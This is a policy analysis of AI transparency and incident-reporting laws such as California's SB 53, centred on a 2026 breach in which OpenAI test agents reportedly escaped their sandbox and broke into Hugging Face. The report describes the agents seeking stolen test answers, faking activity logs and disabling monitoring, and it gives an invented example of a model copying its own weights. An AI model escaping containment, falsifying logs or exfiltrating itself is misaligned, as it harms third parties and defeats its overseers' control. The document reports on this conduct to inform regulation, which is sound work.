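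They mainly argue that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies decide what to reveal. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and the company never published an account of the cause. (SB 53 would not have required one, since the chatbot injured nobody.) Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and a good record can mislead them. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies exploited such uncertainty by calling for more research whenever regulation seemed close.

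Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules from "process regulation", which governs how developers work and includes documentation and reporting duties. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation at once, because the reports provide the missing knowledge and a mistake would mainly result in some unnecessary paperwork.

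Bommasani and colleagues also recommend disclosure and incident reporting now, so the two groups largely agree about laws like SB 53. Casper and colleagues list fifteen measures that would produce evidence. By February 2025 the United States had fully adopted only one, a national AI institute. SB 53 has since added at least five at the state level: risk assessments, plans to reduce risk, descriptions of security measures, whistleblower protection and incident reports. The law does not require developers to register their models, report how much computing power they use, or document how they would shut a model down.

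It is harder to agree on what should happen once the reports arrive. Some companies fear that reporting duties will lead to stricter rules or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not protect itself from such information. Their reply answers the companies' concern but not the opposite one, that lawmakers will keep asking for another year of reports. The FDA took twelve years to go from requiring trans fat labels to a ban, even though the science was already strong. Germany avoided an open-ended wait on supply chain rules by deciding in advance what level of voluntary compliance would count as failure. SB 53 sets no such test, so each legislature will have to decide afresh whether the evidence is enough.

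Shen, Bommasani and colleagues studied AB 2013, a 2024 California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, and identified three gaps that can stop AI disclosure from working. The first is between a law's purpose and the information it requires. AB 2013 requires a company to say whether its data include copyrighted work, but a novelist who wants to know whether a company used her book would need a way to search the data.

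The second gap is enforcement, which AB 2013 does not assign to any agency. The likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, while a company that admits using copyrighted books may face a much more expensive lawsuit, so breaking the disclosure law may be cheaper. Even food labels, which laboratories can check, have been unreliable. When FDA tested a random sample of products in 1994, 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The third gap is that publishing information may not change what developers do.

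SB 53 has stronger enforcement than AB 2013 because it gives the attorney general a clear role and sets a larger penalty. But it still falls well short of the legislature's stated aim of giving the government and the public "timely and accurate information". The legislature left most near misses out of the incident reports and removed the audits that would have tested accuracy.

### Constitutional challenges

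Disclosure laws must also comply with the First Amendment, and courts have already blocked some of California's Proposition 65 warnings for violating it. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to ask for facts and avoid "highly subjective" statements. Two 2024 rulings from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, show why. The court kept in place an order blocking a requirement that online businesses report on how their services might expose children to harmful material. It also found that the social media company X was likely to win its challenge to a law that made platforms report how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation. In both cases, the judges thought the state was forcing companies to give opinions on contested subjects.

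SB 53 is probably legally safer where it asks a company to describe its own procedures or report an event. A published assessment of whether a model could help someone kill fifty people is closer to an opinion, and experts disagree about such risks. Letting companies choose their own methods and thresholds may help the state, because they do not have to repeat an official view, whereas the makers of glyphosate weedkillers would have had to.

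In December 2025 xAI sued California over AB 2013, arguing that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to identify those that might compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. His order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would displace conflicting state laws. If that standard is weak, it could block stronger state AI laws, as the federal cigarette label law of the 1960s blocked states from requiring stronger warnings.

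## What the AI disclosure laws revealed and missed in 2026

### The first complaint about a safety framework

SB 53 had been in force for less than six weeks when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it. In early February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI uses its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, to rate how dangerous each model's abilities are. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said this was the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity. In the framework, OpenAI promises not to release a high-risk model without safeguards, according to Fortune (2026).

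OpenAI adopted safeguards against people who might use the model for hacking, including automated monitoring. The watchdog, the Midas Project, argued that the framework also required safeguards to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do, and that OpenAI had released the model without them (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that these extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, and that its tests had not found such autonomy in this model (Nolan 2026).

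OpenAI weakened its reply by conceding that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led international benchmarks for autonomous work.

The Midas Project could make its case without a leak by comparing OpenAI's framework with the safety report published alongside the model. SB 53 now requires both. But OpenAI had written the promise itself, and it used the safety report to explain what the promise meant. It could also have legally relaxed the framework by publishing a new version with a justification. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

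Enforcing the framework strictly could also discourage caution. OpenAI wrote in the safety report that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "high" threshold. If a cautious rating exposes a company to a penalty of up to $1 million, the company has a reason to rate its next model lower. The attorney general's office told Fortune it would enforce the state's AI laws but declined to confirm or deny an investigation. It has apparently not announced a finding on the complaint.

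### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the agent was its own. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block attacks so that the measurement would be accurate, and had confined the models to a test environment without internet access. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models got out, reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke in to look for them. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company.

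*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by the news site Mission Local, later reported that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the California Attorney General's Office filed in November to open the state's lawsuit. The agents reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

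### Why the law arguably did not require a report

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the breach with the definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the definition's four categories require harm at least as serious as a bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Only the fourth, deception by a model, could apply, and it has three elements. The table sets out the case on each element and includes the faked logs, which came to light after the paper was written.

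| Element | Reasons to think the breach met it | Reasons to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring | The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, tried to pass a test with stolen answers and faked parts of their activity logs | They may simply have used every available means to finish the task |
| This happened outside a test designed to provoke such deception | The test measured hacking skill in a closed environment and was not meant to provoke deception or an attack on a real company | It happened during a safety test with the filters off |
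| The deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk | Hundreds of agents attacked a real company without human direction | The damage was very far from fifty serious injuries or $1 billion |

The breach had to meet all three elements. KQED treated the second element as decisive, reporting that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the text, which excludes only tests designed to provoke the deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena considered the first element uncertain because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, but the faked logs largely resolve that doubt.

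The third element remains the hardest to meet. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers only a narrow set of very large harms. A lawyer for the state could argue that agents able to organise an attack unnoticed make such harms more likely. OpenAI could answer that almost every improvement in a model's abilities does the same. Settling the dispute would require facts that only the developer has at first, such as how hard it was for the agents to escape and what instructions they had received. Under the law, a company must therefore judge the risk before it has to give anyone the evidence. Doctors and hospitals made the same kind of judgement about morcellators, and as a result those cases were not reported to FDA.

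On 10 August, a California Assembly committee held a hearing on the breach. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the Act was never meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. OpenAI did not publish its detailed account until 26 August, so Snow's office may have reached its view without knowing about the faked logs. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

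New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, so New York's shorter deadline would not have helped. Even a mandatory report might not have revealed much. Arnold and Llerena point out that the laws require little more than a date and a brief summary, and in California the report would have gone to a state office, not the public.

### Who supplied the facts

Almost everything the public learned came from companies' voluntary disclosures. Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI admitted responsibility. OpenAI then let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine what its agents had done. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

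OpenAI also set the limits of the outside investigation. The researchers could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how well it had investigated and repaired the damage. The report therefore described the agents' behaviour but left out when OpenAI first had warning signs and what it did about them, which a regulator would most want to know.

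Journalists reported some of what the companies had left out. On 24 July Reuters cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI had not noticed the attack for a week. In early September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

State officials also had to rely on press reports. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent OpenAI a letter that referred to the July Reuters story and another press report. Fifteen states joined the demand for transparency, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office).

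Voluntary disclosures cannot show how often such incidents happen. When KQED published its article in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that a model had escaped its test environment. Other companies may have had no escapes, or may not have disclosed them. A legislator who compared developers by their published incidents would probably be measuring candour as much as safety, and the same problem arises when comparing banks by how many suspicious activity reports they file.

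### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 3 August the chief executive of Hugging Face called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI asked California on 21 August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger protections against cyber incidents throughout development. These would be substantive rules rather than disclosure requirements. No other major AI company had asked for changes to SB 53.

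OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it, so many observers doubted its motives. Business Insider journalist Pranav Dixit suggested that the company could advertise how powerful its unreleased models were and then take credit for slowing them down. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes another sceptic, Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems and argued that the new duties would burden smaller rivals. OpenAI had made the same argument against state regulation a year earlier, when it told the governor that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

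Kimura's objection depends on who would have to comply. If the monitoring duty applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as SB 53's heavier duties do, most small companies would be exempt. Kimura also accepted that the safeguards might be necessary even if they helped OpenAI. Calvin, who had criticised the company in February, welcomed the request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers.

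OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident covers harm to a third party's systems. The state's complaint alleges that experimental agents also compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. Developers might not have to treat such an attack as a serious incident under the proposed monitoring duty, although it could be a better warning of lost control than a small theft of data from a third party.

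California's legislative session ended on 31 August, ten days after the request, apparently without an amendment. OpenAI had meanwhile isolated its tests more strictly, added monitoring, paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It took these steps because of the breach and the publicity, since no law required it to report the breach.

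### Independent assessors

In September Governor Newsom signed two laws on outside assessment of AI. SB 813 sets up a system of "independent verification organisations", which will assess the risks of AI models for companies that request it. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Neither law requires frontier developers to hire an assessor, whereas Illinois requires yearly audits.

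Both bills date from early 2025, before the breach, so the breach does not explain their content, though it may have made them easier to sign. Jerry McNerney, the senator who wrote SB 813, said that it carried out a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel, which reported a year before the breach. He also referred to that week's news about the dangers of AI agents, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

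The law firm WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with a recognised system for AI audits, after Connecticut and Virginia. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, expects such systems to lead to more mandatory audits. That is plausible, because a legislature can hardly require audits before qualified auditors exist. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement but called the California laws a step in the right direction.

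Supporters of SB 1047 think the state lost time by starting with disclosure. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have covered the breach. A former OpenAI employee estimated that it would have put state AI policy about two years ahead. Nobody can test either claim, and Wiener was running for Congress when he made his. Newsom's office responded to critics by noting that he had signed SB 53, which it said "was designed to be updated". Sceptics of disclosure expect politicians to cite a reporting law in this way when people ask why there is no stricter one.

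### California takes OpenAI to court

Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation of the breach by early September. He served OpenAI with a subpoena for information on 30 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November.

The lawsuit relies on two general laws instead of SB 53, one against unfair and deceptive business practices and one against public nuisances, which interfere with rights that many people share. The state alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the state was singling out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California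 sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The investigation produced a figure that no disclosure law had. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The public did not know about the other two-thirds or so. The total does not show how serious the incidents were, and the state complains that OpenAI has refused to give details of all of them. It says the company answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If so, even subpoenas failed to get the full facts within seven weeks.

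The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's company and its foundation. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would come to $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court instead counted each misled customer as a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged practices and change how it tests models. Such an order would bind only one company, but it could later serve as a model for a statute, as California's settlement over lead in jewellery did.

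The complaint also uses OpenAI's openness against it, citing the company's October report that agents inside OpenAI had disabled monitoring and a later study that found more capable models harder to supervise. The state would have had less to quote from a company that published less. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that voluntary reporting exposes cooperative companies to more scrutiny than secretive ones. Mandatory reporting would remove much of that disadvantage.

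Other plaintiffs have asked for more. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly over harm to ChatGPT users. Vinyas (2026) compares the cases in *Vinyas's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, and notes that other states seek remedies ranging from compulsory incident disclosure to a halt on developing new models until outsiders have verified the safeguards. Four days before California sued, advocacy groups asked a court to stop five leading companies from developing AI further, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

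### Bills in Congress

By mid-September, members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The proposal closest to a substantive rule was still an unpublished draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on accounts from two Senate aides and two other people who knew about the talks. Under the draft, developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Officials could stop the release of a model they judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

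The draft would also override state AI laws. Congress could therefore replace state disclosure laws with a power to block models, which would be a large step towards regulation. Or it could weaken that power during negotiations but keep the override, leaving officials with less information than they have now. Senator Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts to test their models.

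It is unclear how much the breach influenced the draft. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, cancelled a committee session scheduled before the August recess, so some work on AI legislation had probably begun by July. Cruz wrote that the talks concerned biological and nuclear threats, which had nothing to do with Hugging Face. The White House was moving in another direction. In late September, executives of leading AI companies met President Trump and endorsed a plan that favours self-regulation, according to WilmerHale.

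### What the responses relied on

The table compares the main responses by the information behind them.

| Response | Known sources of information | How the information came out | Did work start before the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter from state attorneys general, 4 August | Press reports on the breach | Voluntary statements and leaks | No |
| OpenAI's request, 21 August | OpenAI's own experience | Voluntarily | No |
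| SB 813 and AB 1405, September | Advice from the governor's panel, recent news about AI agents | Through a public report and the press | Yes |
| Senate draft, September | Not public | Unknown | Probably in part |
| California's lawsuit, 16 November | OpenAI's answers to investigators and its published reports | Under investigation and voluntarily | No |

None of these responses is known to have used an incident report filed under SB 53. The lawsuit, which accuses OpenAI of breaking its own policies and public assurances, may come closest to a documented use of a mandated disclosure. SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish its safety framework, so the state could use that document as evidence of what the company had promised. The Midas Project's complaint did rely on mandated documents, but it came from a campaign group and has not led to a rule.

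Foreign bribes also came to light through an investigation rather than routine filings, but the SEC could then rely on the general duty to disclose material facts. SB 53 has no similar general duty, so California's investigators turned to consumer protection and nuisance law.

SB 53 had one indirect effect. Because it was already in force, legislators could ask at the August hearing why it had not applied, and OpenAI could propose amendments instead of a new law. The European Commission similarly used the poor results of company reporting to argue for due diligence duties. But even without SB 53, the breach would have embarrassed lawmakers, and they would have learned the same facts from the same companies.

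### Reports still out of sight

Only a few offices may know what some of the evidence produced by SB 53 contains. The law requires OpenAI to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of catastrophic risk from the models it uses internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, which had noticed irregular activity two months earlier, so a candid summary might have included the problem before the attack. Outsiders cannot check, because the summaries are exempt from public records requests.

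The state's first yearly reports on critical safety incidents and whistleblowing are not due until January 2027. If officials count only events that meet the legal definition, the incident report could show no incidents at OpenAI in 2026, even though the company told the state that year that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. A legislator who read only that report would be badly misled.

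European regulators may learn more, because the EU's code of practice also covers breaches that hurt nobody, but those reports go to the AI Office, not the public. In July, Arnold and Llerena still expected the first useful information from Europe to come later. They note that the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with governments outside the EU, but only after both sides agree on how to protect it.

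## Proposals to make AI reports usable for rule-making

Less than three weeks after California's legislature ended its session without amending SB 53, Governor Newsom told state officials to propose changes. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents working to defeat security protocols and apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products. Officials must recommend a new definition of a critical safety incident that covers events like the Hugging Face breach. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that they must also draft safety rules that include a "kill switch", an idea from the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

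The most detailed response is LawAI's *Recommended Amendments to California’s AI Incident Reporting Provisions*. LawAI, a legal research group, also published Arnold and Llerena's July article on the breach, so the two are not independent sources where they agree. Two think tanks have since defended SB 53's general approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer, Bateman and colleagues agree in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53, but say the law should not be the last word. The guide's writers include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three scholars who led the California Report, and a researcher who now works for the state office that receives the incident reports.

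### Reporting before anyone is hurt

Arnold and Llerena propose requiring companies to report the information that would most change officials' understanding of the risks. This includes unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures. Companies would have to report theft of a model or loss of control even if nobody was harmed.

LawAI proposes a list of reportable events that a developer can observe. A developer would have to report when someone gains unauthorised access to an unreleased model's weights, when a model gets around its developer's controls, or when a model carries out a cyberattack on its own. The developer would not have to judge whether the event had raised the risk of catastrophe. It would also report near misses and anything else it believed was important to public safety.

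SB 53 covers incidents only if they involve a model above its computing threshold, and public data do not show whether the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was above that threshold. LawAI would apply the reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training.

Europe's experience supports that change. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the breach, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. But the AI Act applies most clearly to models on the EU market, and OpenAI had no plans to release the internal model. LawAI thinks the duty to report probably arose because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, also took part. OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

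The FRONTIER Act is a similar proposal in Congress. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require no harm, and gives developers 72 hours to report, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong.

The main drawback of a lower threshold is that companies would have to file more reports. OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times in testing, so it alone might have had to file that many reports.

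### The same questions for every company

SB 53's findings, in AGORA's copy of the law, call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". But a developer only has to report an incident's date, why it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain" description. Two companies could describe similar incidents so differently that nobody could compare them.

Arnold and Llerena list the questions a useful report would answer, several of which come from the computer scientist Stephen Casper. The questions include how hard it was to escape the test environment, what instructions the model had, how long the company took to notice, and whether it had seen anything similar before. A company that investigates an incident properly has to answer most of these anyway, so writing the answers down should take little extra work. But finding the answers can take weeks. Arnold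 and Llerena suggest a brief notice first and a full report once the company has dealt with the incident.

Safety frameworks are also hard to compare. Singer and colleagues say that one of the choices California has to make early is how detailed the frameworks should be. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes letting a federal agency identify the best practices in companies' frameworks and make them binding. The agency could then use the published frameworks directly in rule-making, but companies might respond by promising less.

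### Reports on a schedule

If a law requires reports only after incidents, officials receive none in a year without incidents, even if the risk is rising. SB 53's quarterly summaries of internal use partly fill this gap, but they cover only the assessments a developer chooses to do. LawAI proposes replacing them with quarterly reports on each category of catastrophic risk and on AI that automates AI research. A developer would also have 24 hours to tell the state if a risk rose substantially above the level it last reported.

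ARI (2026) proposes that companies send the federal government confidential quarterly reports covering only automated AI research. The reports would use figures that an auditor can check and describe how far humans still oversee the work. Companies would report material changes within four business days, the same deadline that listed companies have for reporting major events to investors.

Regular reports take staff time even when nothing has happened, and companies may start copying last quarter's text, as many did with supply-chain statements. But regular reports also give a company less reason to rush its tests before a launch, an argument Arnold and Llerena take from the evaluation group METR.

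### Power to change the questions and to investigate

California's legislature can amend SB 53 every year, but Congress may take years to update a statute even when most members agree. ARI therefore wants any federal law to let an agency revise which developers the law covers and which incidents they must report. LawAI would give California's Office of Emergency Services similar power to add categories of incident. Arnold and Llerena would also let officials remove events from the list once they understand them well enough.

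The same power could weaken a reporting law. In 2006 EPA used its discretion to excuse thousands of factories from reporting quantities to the Toxics Release Inventory. LawAI's version is safer in this respect because it lets officials add categories to a list fixed by the legislature.

Even a good form will leave questions open. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws do not specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence a company must keep. LawAI proposes letting the Office of Emergency Services demand records and testimony, examine the systems with outside experts and publish its findings, and requiring developers to keep the evidence for five years. Such investigations would be expensive for an emergency-management office, which would have to compete with AI companies for specialists. They might also achieve less than intended,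 since California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information.

A few proposals would let the agency that receives a report also act on it. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that a government agency find the root cause of an incident and then order all relevant AI companies to improve their security. According to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, the FRONTIER Act would send reports to the Commerce Department, whose secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under either proposal, the agency's role would be closer to the FDA's than to that of California's emergency office.

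### Passing the reports on

Most of the work is done once a company has written a report, so Arnold and Llerena treat sharing it as an easy way to get more from it. SB 53 does not let officials send incident reports to other developers whose models might fail in the same way, and it does not let them share the internal-use summaries at all. LawAI proposes letting officials share both kinds of document with federal agencies and other states that protect them equally well, and send confidential alerts to companies with the same weakness.

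New York may be able to start sharing AI safety reports with other states without a new law. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests doing this through a platform that state financial regulators already use to exchange confidential information. New York's AI office is part of its financial regulator, which makes the proposal more practical.

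### Outside checks

Illinois requires yearly audits, and California now has a voluntary system of assessors. ARI would add private assessors if a market for them develops, but leave every binding decision to the government. The FRONTIER Act would have congressional auditors report each year on whether AI auditors remained independent of the companies they audit. After Enron, Congress addressed the same risk of auditors losing their independence at accounting firms.

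Verification is probably the most expensive proposal. The draft bill that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for a federal AI centre to run its reporting and verification schemes, according to LawAI. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned in June that verification also still lacked evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors, which would take years to develop. It feared that Congress would override state laws before a federal replacement was ready. FAI notes that the FRONTIER Act would override new state laws on auditing and incident reporting.

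### One form, filled in

The form below combines LawAI's observable events with Arnold and Llerena's questions. In the invented incident it uses, a developer asks an unreleased model to speed up a slow computing job. The model finds a working password in an old log, uses it to open the server that stores its own weights, and starts copying them to another machine. An automatic limit on data transfers stops it.

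| Field | Entry | Policy question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Model got round controls and gained access to unreleased weights | Which failures are common enough to need a rule? |
| Status of the model | Internal use only, no release planned | Should safety rules apply before release? |
| Safeguards in place | Network isolation on, hacking filters off | Should the law set conditions for testing without filters? |
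| Instructions | Reduce running time; no mention of passwords or weights | Could this happen in ordinary use? |
| How the barrier failed | Password left in a log | Would a basic security standard have prevented it? |
| Detection | Automatic limit, six hours after the password was first used; human reviewers missed it | Should monitoring be compulsory, and how fast must it work? |
| Time to regain control | 25 minutes | Should developers have to prove they can shut a model down? |
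| Actual and possible harm | None; 2% of the weights copied within the company | How much protection do weights need? |
| Frequency | Third similar event in 40,000 test runs | Is the problem rare, and is it growing? |
| Repairs and evidence | Passwords replaced, logs preserved | Can an investigator check this account? |

SB 53 would not require a report of this event, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived no one. LawAI's amendments would.

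The frequency field would record how often the product was used, which the FDA's databases do not. Officials could then distinguish three events in 40,000 runs from three in 400. The detection field would help them set a limit on how long developers take to notice such events. Suppose five developers typically took five minutes, fifteen minutes, forty minutes, six hours and nine days. Officials could propose a one-hour limit knowing that three of the five already met it, much as EPA bases its minimum standards for toxic emissions on the best-performing plants.

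These figures would still omit escapes that nobody noticed, so the company with the weakest monitoring might file the fewest reports. An auditor could test for this by staging harmless escapes and counting how many each company caught.

### Objections to wider reporting

Companies may look less hard for problems they would have to report. Arnold and Llerena see this danger in laws that require companies to report their risk assessments but set no minimum standard for them, since a careless assessment leaves less to disclose. LawAI proposes requiring reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, which would make deliberate ignorance a violation. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites nuclear energy as a precedent, where governance frameworks aim to prevent "strategic overlooking" of risks.

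Regulators could also offer companies protection in return for candid reports. Aviation regulators protect people who report incidents from some sanctions, and LawAI suggests a milder version for the EU. Arnold and Llerena propose letting companies combine and anonymise their reports. However, protection from sanctions could let a negligent company escape a penalty, and anonymity would stop officials from comparing developers. Requiring companies to detect incidents avoids these problems but depends on audits.

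Another worry is that attackers could learn from the reports how to break in. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from public records requests and requires officials to "strongly consider" cybersecurity and trade secrets before passing the reports on, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. In the example, officials could publish the type of event and the detection time but withhold how the barrier failed until other companies had checked their own systems. Someone could still steal the reports from the government, and that risk grows with every agency that holds a copy.

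Small agencies may also receive more reports than they can read. If five developers each filed 80 reports a year and each report took an analyst two days, reviewing them would occupy about four people. That is manageable, and 400 reports is a tiny number compared with the six million the FDA handles each year. But the estimate would be far too low if heavy fines led companies to report every odd result, as banks do with suspicious transactions. Singer and colleagues treat how to sort incident reports as a decision to make at the start. Fixed fields would help because software could pick out the urgent cases.

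The hardest objection to answer is that a detailed form may lock in today's ideas about risk. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53's modest demands leave room to experiment while producing information for later rules. LawAI's category for anything a developer considers important would cover some developments the form didn't anticipate, and officials could revise the rest of the form. But every revision makes new reports harder to compare with old ones, as happened with toxic emissions data when factories changed their estimation methods. Making a few fields permanent, such as detection time and frequency, would keep some of the data comparable.

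### Safeguards now

Some critics think better reports are the wrong goal. ARI points out that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk even after finding one in a model already in use. In ARI's view, a company could lawfully publish a framework saying it does essentially nothing about such risks. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* similarly objects that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions". It found that SB 53 aligned partially with three of its ten principles, vaguely with five and not at all with two. But a law written only for disclosure was bound to score badly on a test that includes shutdown controls and limits on release.

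In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) proposes that the government decide whether each frontier model is safe before its release. Federal officials have already done something like this without a statute. In June the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. But approval before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the agents escaped during testing.

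A common objection to setting rules now, implied by the Institute for Security and Technology's warning, is that nobody yet knows how to measure whether a model is safe enough. That is a good reason to be cautious about a general safety test, but a much weaker reason to delay rules on secure test environments or on the ability to shut a model down, since engineers can check both today. No one needs a year of incident reports to know that the password in the invented example should not have been in the log.

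The two approaches are also compatible. ARI's own plan includes quarterly reports, and Newsom's order calls for both wider reporting and new safety rules. On 18 November, before SB 53's first annual incident report was due, his office announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).
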